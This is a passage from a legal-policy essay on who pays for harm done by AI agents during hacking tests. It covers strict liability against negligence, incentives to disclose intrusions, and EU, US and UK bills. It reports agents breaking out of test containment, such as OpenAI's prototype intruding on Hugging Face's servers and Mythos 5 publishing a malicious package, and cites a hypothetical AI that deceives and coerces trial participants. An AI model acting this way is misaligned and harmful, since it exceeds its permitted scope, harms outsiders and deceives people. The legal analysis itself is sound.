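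As in Lior's argument for vicarious liability, the choice of rule affects how often the developer acts. Shavell's example is a careful driver who goes out on a whim because, under negligence, he pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. If he had to pay for every pedestrian he hit, he would have to consider whether the trip was worth it.

Suppose a developer is considering five campaigns of hacking tests. Each would cause an expected $0.5 million of harm to outsiders even if the developer took reasonable care. These figures are invented.

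| Campaign | Worth to the developer | Worth minus expected harm | The same, if outsiders also gain 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fifth | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Under negligence the developer runs all five campaigns, because each is worth something to it and it pays for none of the harm. Under strict liability it runs three, because the fourth and fifth would cost it more than they bring in. If nobody outside the company benefits, three is the right number, with a combined net benefit to everyone of $0.9 million, compared with $0.5 million for five.

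Ramakrishnan doubts that the two rules differ this much in practice, since a jury could find that running a test at all was careless. That is plausible for one obviously reckless test, but less so for a finding that a developer should have stopped after the third campaign, because the jury would need to know what each campaign was worth to the company.

Strict liability may also lead to better care than negligence when courts know less than Shavell first assumed. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep the crane because a victim would struggle to prove that it needed a new one. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any accident, so it has a reason to replace the crane even if a victim couldn't prove that it should. In a hacking test, choices that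 are similarly hard for a court to assess might include how attentively staff read transcripts, or whether they give an agent a more capable model than the exercise needs.

Strict liability can make victims less careful, since they expect compensation. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the harm and each side's level of care can give both sides the right incentives. This seems a minor problem for intrusions, because companies have to defend themselves against ordinary criminals anyway and would rarely recover all their losses.

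Strict liability also gives a weaker incentive when injured parties can't recover their full losses. The restaurant-ordering company in the earlier example could recover at most $600,000 of its $1 million loss. If injured parties generally recovered 60% of their losses, the developer would expect to pay $0.3 million per campaign instead of $0.5 million, and would run four campaigns.

### What outsiders gain from a test

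Now suppose each campaign also gives other people safety knowledge worth $0.4 million. Other developers learn which safeguards fail, and software companies learn which flaws to fix. All five campaigns are now worth running for society as a whole, with a combined net benefit of $2.5 million. Under strict liability, the developer would run only three, with a combined net benefit of $2.1 million.

With these figures, negligence does better than strict liability only when outsiders gain more than $0.2 million from each campaign. Nobody has measured that gain for real tests.

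Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability, properly applied, discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. He would reward benefits to outsiders through separate subsidies, which Congress already funds on a large scale. Exempting developers from liability for the harm they cause is itself a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, because it also rewards work that benefits no one else. He adds that a developer that pays for every accident it causes has a reason to invent new precautions.

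Ramakrishnan's objection to subsidies is strongest for small choices about how a model behaves. A developer that would be strictly liable if a user turned code from its model into an attack has a reason to make the model refuse requests for such code, and a general grant to the company would not remove that reason.

Tests are easier to subsidise. A grant of $0.4 million per campaign would reduce the developer's net cost to $0.1 million, and the developer would then run all five. The funder would still have to guess what the knowledge was worth. To avoid paying for campaigns that nobody learns from, it could fund only tests whose results the developer shares.

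The disagreement is partly about who benefits from AI work. Weil argues in *The limits of liability* (2024) that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable models, while third parties bear most of the risk. If so, a developer that pays for the harm is paying the costs of its own activity. But one company's safety research also helps its competitors, and Weil accepts that liability alone cannot solve public goods problems of this kind.

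Strict liability for released models would also change the calculation if part of the $0.4 million is harm that a test prevents after release, because the developer would have to pay for that harm and so would have a reason to run the test. If the whole $0.4 million were harm of this kind, the developer would run all five campaigns without a grant. Making developers strictly liable for tests but not for releases would be a mistake, because they could then save money by testing less and releasing sooner.

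### Harm larger than the company's assets

The example so far assumes that the developer can pay for the harm. When an accident could cost more than the company owns, negligence gives it more reason to take care than strict liability does, as Ramakrishnan's table of safety regimes showed, but still not enough reason.

He thinks this also affects whom a company's management listens to. Under negligence, its lawyers can tell management that good testing offers some protection against ruin, but they can't make that argument under strict liability. Under any kind of liability, a company that expects a judgment it cannot pay may also gamble on riskier projects in the hope of earning enough to cover it.

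Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that did not happen. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond their own loss).

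The same reasoning could apply to a test. If a jury decided that the test in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $20 billion loss, Weil's method would add $20 million to the damages the victims could prove.

American courts generally require malice or recklessness for such awards, and Weil expects that victims could not prove either in most AI cases. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that awards of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. Judges or legislators could relax the malice or recklessness requirement, but the constitutional limit is harder to avoid.

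Estimating the risk would be harder still. Weil points out that a regulator would have to make the same estimate before anything had gone wrong, with less evidence. He told Filan that juries need not be accurate as long as their errors are not consistently too high or too low. That seems optimistic for a 1 in 1,000 chance, since a jury that picked 1 in 100 would multiply the award by ten and nobody could show that its estimate was wrong.

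Developers might also prevent small accidents without removing the danger behind them. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this and says that damages should be highest where preventing the small harm would also help prevent the large one. If an agent attacked a website during a hacking test, its developer would then deserve little credit for blocking that site and much more for reducing the agent's tendency to attack strangers.

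Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or investors willing to put up the money instead, could not deploy the model. The premium would make the developer pay for risk before any accident. The insurer would also give a second opinion on the risk, which would help with a problem van der Merwe and colleagues describe, where companies judge their own risks and the ones that go ahead fastest may be the ones that underestimate them most.

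According to Weil, current insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap and may be unable to price unprecedented catastrophes. They add that some scholars think insurers supervise their customers less well than people hope. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that mainstream tort theory, which counts on insurance to compensate victims, is biased towards strict liability. The usual way around insurers' limits is to require operators to buy insurance and cap their liability, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1957. Weil rejects this for AI because the public would bear the worst losses.

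An insurance rule that applied only when a developer deployed a model would not have covered OpenAI's test, which took place before release. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes covering training as well, and a legislature should add testing. The paper also suggests paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Such a fund could pay for tests that mostly benefit outsiders.

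### Looking for one's own intrusions

Two of Anthropic's first three victims learned of the intrusions only because the company searched its own records. Victims cannot sue over intrusions they do not know about, so a developer in Anthropic's position can avoid most claims by not searching.

Ramakrishnan thinks that tort law encourages AI companies to avoid testing for risks. A company that investigates its risks can point to its diligence, but it also creates evidence that it caused harm and knew about the danger. Makers of other risky products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test. He notes that AI developers have no comparable regulator, although the public depends heavily on those developers for information about the risks.

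To compare the rules, suppose a developer suspects that an old test broke into somebody's computers. Searching its logs would cost $100,000, and the victim's recoverable loss is $600,000. If the developer stays quiet, the victim has a one in three chance of discovering the intrusion and tracing it to the developer. Under a negligence rule, assume the victim has an even chance of proving carelessness.

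| Rule | Expected cost of searching and telling the victim | Expected cost of staying quiet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $700,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Negligence | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

On these figures, honesty costs more under strict liability than under negligence. But the search may also find evidence of carelessness. If that evidence raised the victim's chance of winning a negligence claim from 50% to 80%, honesty would cost $580,000, and the difference would be almost as large as under strict liability.

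In 2024, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested that strict liability might be a remedy, because a company has less reason to avoid evidence of its carelessness if liability doesn't depend on carelessness. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought it was a partial remedy at best. Evidence of bad behaviour would still increase punitive damages, and proof that the company caused the harm would become more damaging, because the victim would have to prove little else. His later view fits unnoticed intrusions better, because the missing fact in those cases is usually whose agent did it.

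Anthropic searched anyway, and so far the threat of lawsuits has not stopped developers from publishing, though Google's case came out only through the press. The developers that came forward did so before any court had ordered a developer to pay for an intrusion. LASST's complaint against OpenAI cites METR's findings, which exist because OpenAI let outside investigators see its transcripts. Company lawyers have probably noticed that giving outsiders this access can help someone bring a complaint.

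### Evidence from other fields

Vaccines are the usual example of liability driving out something useful. Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits probably pushed vaccine makers out of the market or reduced production. He cites Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that after Congress shielded the makers, research flourished, regulators approved several new vaccines and prices partly stabilised. Since the 1980s, a fund financed by a tax on each dose has compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. A similar fund could compensate the victims of AI tests, but it would give testers no reason to be careful unless their contributions rose when they had accidents.

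Driving is a counterexample. Shavell notes that drivers in France and Germany are usually strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists they injure. People there still drive. Liability does seem to affect how people drive. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that road deaths rose by about 6% where American states had reduced drivers' liability through no-fault insurance laws, although estimates vary. Drivers receive most of the benefit of their own trips, so driving is weak evidence about activities that mainly help other people.

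Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits can uncover dangers, and cites evidence that private lawyers have helped to start car recalls by investigating defects. Lawyers have more reason to investigate when they must prove that a design was bad. He also cites studies that found the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the payout does. This helps explain why negligence cases, which expose internal documents, can change behaviour even when the awards are modest. Concern for its reputation may also lead a company to hide an accident that nobody would ever sue over.

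The closest parallel to AI testing is probably toxic chemicals. Legal scholars have long argued that manufacturers can be better off not studying whether their products cause disease, since a victim who cannot prove causation gets nothing. A developer deciding whether to read its old logs faces almost the same choice. The scholars' argument is mainly about incentives, supported by litigation history, and does not show how much testing chemical companies would otherwise have done.

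### Making it safer to come forward

A legal duty to report intrusions would leave companies less choice about whether to disclose them. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, thinks greater transparency would also make liability work better. The duty would have to require companies to look for intrusions, because a duty to report only the ones they know about would give them another reason not to look. Looking need not take long. Anthropic found its first three intrusions within a day, though it missed the one from January. Companies would also have to tell the victim as well as a regulator, because the victim can't change its passwords or make a claim until it knows about the intrusion. Some reporting duties already exist.

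Another approach is to make silence more expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages for a developer that harms someone and fails to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example above, under strict liability, a concealed intrusion that was later discovered would have to cost the developer $2.1 million, or 3.5 times the victim's loss, for disclosure to be no more expensive than silence. If the chance of discovery were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 3, the figure would be $14 million. Extra damages will therefore work poorly for the intrusions that victims are least likely to notice. Ramakrishnan doubts that any adjustment to liability can fully solve the problem, and wants independent bodies with the legal power to check what developers investigate.

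Credit for self-reporting has the same aim and is easier to accept, but it should reduce fines and punitive damages, not compensation. Otherwise, victims would receive less because the developer came forward. American aviation has a roughly similar rule. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The concession does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not affect claims by anyone who was hurt. Weil's damages for near-catastrophes would need a similar discount, because otherwise they would fall most heavily on developers that disclosed a frightening accident.

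Legislators could also keep self-critical reports out of court. Congress did this with the National Transportation Safety Board, whose conclusions about the cause of a crash cannot be used in a lawsuit for damages. A similar rule for AI tests would make negligence much harder to prove. OpenAI's technical report is the best public evidence that it had warnings before 7 July, and if the report were inadmissible, Hugging Face would have to prove the same facts through slow and expensive requests for documents. The rule would hurt victims much less under strict liability, because they would not have to prove carelessness.

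Outside evaluators need a different kind of protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the hacking statute for good-faith security research. The policy expects researchers to design their work to avoid harm, and it does not stop a private victim from suing. A legislature could go further and protect evaluators from lawsuits if they isolated their tests, kept logs and told victims promptly. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such conditional protection removes the reason to do more than the conditions require, which could freeze safety practice while people still know little about it, so the conditions would need regular revision.

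A liability shield is easier to justify for a non-profit evaluator than for a developer. A non-profit that publishes its findings captures almost none of their value, so even modest expected liability could stop its work. Ramakrishnan has also suggested extra damages for developers that cause harm without having hired independent evaluators, which would work only if evaluators can afford to operate. A reasonable compromise would be to hold non-profit evaluators liable only for negligence, and to make the developer pay for other accidents if it supplied the model and receives the results.

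## What current laws and bills would change

Lawmakers have taken up several of these ideas, but usually with released products in mind, so even a bill that looks generous to victims may not cover someone harmed during a test. As of early December 2026, the AI-specific law most helpful to such a victim was probably section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which stops a developer from blaming the AI but gives the victim no new grounds to sue.

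### Europe's testing clauses

Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. This exclusion would have covered OpenAI's prototype even if OpenAI had tested it in the EU.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. If an agent breaks out of a simulation, the exercise probably does not become a real-world test, because nobody planned one. AISI's July exercise would have come closer had it taken place in the EU, because AISI opened the internet connection on purpose. But AISI was studying what the models would do, not checking whether they complied with the Act.

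Two clauses of the EU AI Act deal with compensation. Article 57(12) covers regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes for trying out a system under a regulator's supervision, not the sealed-off computers used in hacking tests. A company in such a programme remains liable for any damage its experiment does to third parties. Article 60(9) makes companies liable in the same way for real-world tests outside these programmes. But Article 60 covers only the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing, and hacking evaluations are not on the list.

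Neither clause creates a new claim, so the victim must rely on existing liability law, which differs between countries. French law has no general rule against compensating purely financial loss, so a French company that proved fault and causation could recover its investigation costs. German courts usually compensate such losses only if the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim or caused the loss deliberately and immorally.

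Article 57(12) also contains a rule that American legislators could copy. If the company follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it under the Act, but anyone it harms can still claim compensation.

Once a developer releases one of the most capable models in the EU, the EU AI Act requires it to assess and reduce serious risks from the model and report serious incidents. Regulators can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the fine does not go to the victim. Axios reports that the EU has begun enforcing the Act, though its main rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

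### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct involving AI. The claimant would still have had to prove the defendant's fault. But if the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's behaviour unless the defendant proved otherwise. For systems outside the high-risk list, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

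Both companies and individuals could have used these rules, and the proposal did not require a sale. The rules would have helped a company in Hugging Face's position most with a complaint about missing monitoring, where causation is hardest to prove, and little with a complaint about the restart of 7 July. The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence, but only about high-risk systems, so this power would not have covered the logs of a hacking test.

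The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposed AI Liability Directive and would withdraw it, which it did that October. Victims of careless tests therefore depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof. The presumptions in the new Product Liability Directive would not help a company harmed by such a test, because that directive compensates only human beings.

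### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal claim for harm caused by AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025. It would settle the dispute over whether software is a product by treating every AI system as one. It also counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, which would remove the obstacle to claims for pure economic loss.

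The bill would let a claimant sue over a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product, or a defect. Only the defect claim imposes strict liability, and it requires the claimant to show that the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". Someone harmed by an unreleased model could not show that, because its developer had neither sold nor distributed it.

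The claim over careless design is more promising. The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, and its definition of design includes the choice of training data, training, testing and any unexpected skills or behaviour that appear. This definition of design answers Ramakrishnan's objection that developers find a model's weights rather than design them. Because design includes testing, a victim could argue that running a test with poor containment was careless design.

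But another subsection requires anyone who alleges a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative existed when the developer sold or distributed the system. A judge might conclude that the bill does not cover unreleased models, or that this requirement does not apply to them because it makes no sense in their case. The claimant does not have to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

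Hugging Face might not be able to sue under the bill, because section 301 gives the right to sue to the federal attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, and does not mention companies. This may be a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and refers to harm to a "business or consumer". If a court applied section 301 literally, the people whose details the agents copied could sue, but the company whose servers the agents broke into could not.

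The bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even over earlier harm, so it could in principle cover the July intrusion. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which would help the victims who learned of an intrusion only from a developer. As of August 2026, however, the bill had only been introduced and referred to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

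The bill has had some influence. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, a later Senate draft would also allow negligence and strict liability claims and add a duty of care for chatbots. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* has similar provisions on developers and on companies that modify or misuse a system.

### Congress's response to the Hugging Face intrusion

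The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was ready two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to stop their models.

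In September, two other House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write security standards for AI agents. In *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, Sabin (2026) presents the bill as a response to the same breach.

Neither bill is mainly about compensation, but standards would help victims indirectly. Juries have had few settled practices to judge testers against, and a developer that ignored a published NIST standard on containment would find it much harder to argue that it had been careful.

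The bill that would help a test victim most is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, it would do so by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, with different conditions for each:

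- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

OpenAI was both operator and developer in July. The operator rule would be difficult to use against it, for the same reasons that knowledge is hard to prove under existing law, but the developer rule would be much easier to use. A company that runs a hacking test can hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, so the parties would argue only about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

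That would amount to a negligence claim, but under a statute that already compensates investigation and repair costs. The developer rule closely resembles the new duty Ramakrishnan proposes.

The developer rule has two difficulties. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars civil suits over the negligent design of software, and Congress would have to reconcile that bar with the new claim. The rule would also make carelessness a basis for criminal liability, which is unusual for a serious offence. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. That threat might discourage a company from measuring its models' hacking ability, since a good measurement would prove that it knew. The "should have known" standard reduces the temptation to avoid testing, but a company that had never tested would still have an argument against liability.

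Hawley promoted the bill at a Senate hearing the day before he introduced it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what agents do, particularly when no human intended the hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

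A week later Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, published a draft called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm done by agents. This would help people harmed during tests more than a bill written for customers would, provided the final version covers unreleased agents. On the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

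Congress had not passed any of these measures by early December 2026. They too will lapse in January unless it acts, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Rhode Island's strict liability bill

Rhode Island legislators have twice considered making AI developers liable for accidental harm, however careful they were. Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the 2025 version, which would have covered harm to people other than an AI system's users. In the announcement, which What's Up Newp reprinted, they argued that if a system does something harmful that its user neither intended nor could have expected, the victim has no claim against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent. Weil endorsed the bill.

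The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) dropped that limit. A developer would have been liable for any injury caused by AI conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. The court would have presumed that the AI had the necessary intent or knowledge if a person acting the same way would have had it. The developer could have tried to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states.

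This solves most of the intent problems facing someone harmed by a test. The bill does not require a sale, and a person who had spent days copying Hugging Face's code and passwords would clearly have committed a crime. But the developer is liable only if the user neither intended the AI's conduct nor caused it through negligence. Although the bill's sponsors pictured the user as a customer, a developer testing its own model is the user.

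OpenAI could therefore try to escape strict liability by arguing that its own decision to resume testing was careless. Hugging Face could then sue for negligence but would probably recover less, perhaps much less, because negligence law is stricter about compensating financial loss. Legislators could rule out this argument by adding that a developer running its own model does not count as a user.

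The bill also excludes harm caused by the negligence of an intermediary that "fine-tuned, scaffolded, or otherwise modified" the system. In tests like Irregular's, if connecting a model to a badly built test environment counts as scaffolding, Anthropic could avoid liability by attributing the harm to Irregular's mistake, and the victim would have to sue Irregular instead.

The 2026 bill also gave developers a complete defence if the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), this was a defence only to strict liability. The 2026 bill extended it to liability under the common law and existing statutes, which could have left some victims worse off than they are now. For example, a developer that had wrongly told its model that nothing it could reach was real could argue that the model had behaved as a reasonable human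 tester would, and so avoid liability for its own carelessness. Ramakrishnan warned about this absurd result with the example of the poisonous mushroom.

A House committee held the bill for further study in March, according to the tracker BillTrack50, and *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the bills that failed that session. If its sponsors try again in 2027, they should define "user" more carefully and return to the 2025 version of the defence.

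### Illinois's liability shield

Illinois considered the opposite approach in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through AI conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

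Under a liability shield limited to disasters, a careless developer that had completed the required paperwork would be liable if its agent killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100. Liability for ordinary intrusions would not change, since no known victim of a test in 2026 has lost anything near the shield's $1 billion threshold.

The shield would usually not have covered a test that caused a disaster, because the developer had to publish its transparency report when it released the model. But under the bill, a developer with a similar safety protocol could also qualify by signing an agreement to give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, or by accepting certain European safety requirements. A developer that had signed such an agreement might have claimed protection for a test of an unreleased model.

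OpenAI at first testified in favour of the bill. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", and in May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield. The bill then missed its deadline, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May. Without its main supporter, the bill is unlikely to return in the same form.

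### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it covers models that a developer uses only internally. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

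The law sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. In an explainer for technical staff at AI companies, LawAI says that an incident is reportable only if it involved death, bodily injury, a catastrophe or at least a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. LawAI concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify. By the same reasoning, the leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images, which OpenAI later admitted, probably did not qualify either.

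Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the intrusion, the report would have had to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI would have sent the report to the state, and the law does not require the developer to tell the victim. SB 53 also protects the confidentiality of what companies submit, so victims will have difficulty obtaining these reports.

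Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A victim could still use a developer's published framework as evidence. If the framework promised to isolate dangerous tests and the developer did not, a jury might well consider that careless.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. It also gives victims no right to sue for violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

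A separate Illinois bill, summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), may do more to prevent accidents. Both chambers had passed it by the end of May. It would require large developers to manage the risks of internal use and undergo an independent audit every year. An auditor who examined a developer's test environments might find a forgotten internet connection before an agent did.

Reporting laws could do more for victims if they required developers to report events such as unauthorised access to an outside system, however small the loss. For now, LawAI recommends that companies report near misses voluntarily.

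### Federal attempts to override state law

Negligence and trespass are mostly matters of state law, so a federal override could remove claims that victims already have. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

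In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In exchange, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents to federal and state regulators and accept outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on another draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

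If a federal override covered only state statutes written for AI, a company like Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, and the suits against OpenAI by LASST and California's attorney general could continue under the Unfair Competition Law. But none of these plaintiffs could rely on section 1714.46. If the override covered any state law as applied to AI, all of those claims would be at risk. A federal duty of care might replace them, but only if victims could sue under it themselves instead of relying on a federal agency to act.

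After the July intrusion, dozens of organisations signed Public Citizen's open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), which asked Congress to preserve states' authority to adopt stronger protections. The signatories also pointed out that OpenAI had designed the test environment, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards, and that no enforceable standard applied to any of these.

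The White House now favours lawsuits over new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Stanciuc reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents, and Eastland expects conflict over who will pay in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Johnson also finds no clear answer in existing law in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Relying on lawsuits while overriding the state laws that make them possible would leave victims with very little recourse. If the White House is serious about liability, it would need to exempt ordinary tort law from any override, and preferably support something like the Hawley–Murphy developer rule.

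### Guidance from lawyers in Britain and America

Texts that no legislature has passed may also influence judges. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, published a statement on how it thinks existing English law applies to AI liability. Because an AI system is not a person in English law, the taskforce sees no basis for holding its owner vicariously liable for harm it causes. A victim would normally have to prove negligence by the people who built, tested or used the system, whether or not it had been released.

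The statement does not bind courts, but it may influence them. In 2019 the taskforce published a similar statement on crypto-assets, and within weeks a High Court judge relied on it to treat Bitcoin as property. A British victim who makes the enterprise liability argument will now probably have to explain why the taskforce is wrong. The statement does not change the rule on pure economic loss.

In the United States, the American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by Mark Geistfeld, who has written on vicarious liability and insurance. The Institute chose to write principles, which recommend what the law should be, because courts had decided too few AI cases for a Restatement. It has not adopted a final text, and its projects often take many years. A final text would give a judge facing a claim like Hugging Face's a more authoritative source to cite than law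 review articles, particularly on whether an intrusion should be an exception to the economic loss rule.

### The Hugging Face facts under each measure

The table applies each measure as if it had been in force in July 2026 and had governed OpenAI's test. For the European and British measures, this means treating the test and the victim as if they had been in that jurisdiction.

| Measure | Would it reach the test? | What would Hugging Face have to prove? | Status in early December 2026 |
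|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, because the prototype was unreleased and the test was not a real-world test as the Act defines it | Whatever national tort law requires | In force, with the main high-risk rules still to come |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Probably | Fault, with some help on causation | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Perhaps, as careless design, but not under strict liability | Careless design or testing, and probably a better alternative; a company may be unable to sue | Not passed; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
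| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes | That OpenAI lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known its agents could hack | Introduced on 1 October; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| CLAIM Act | Probably, unless it requires a release | Less than under current law | Draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act and Stop Rogue AI Act | Perhaps, through government orders or standards | Neither is mainly about compensation, but a breached standard would be evidence of carelessness | Not passed; lapse on 3 January 2027 |
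| Rhode Island H 8052 | Yes, unless OpenAI counts as a careless user | That a human who did the same would have committed a tort or crime | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No, because the loss was far below $1 billion | The same as now | Returned to committee on 22 May |
| California SB 53 | Yes, but the incident was probably below the reporting threshold | Gives no claim | In force since 1 January 2026 |
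| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Gives no claim | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal override of state AI laws | It could remove section 1714.46 and, if broad, most state claims | Depends on whether victims could sue under a federal duty of care | Drafts only |
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement | Yes | Negligence, including a loss that English law compensates | Published in July 2026; not binding |
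| American Law Institute principles | Not settled | Not settled | Still in preparation |
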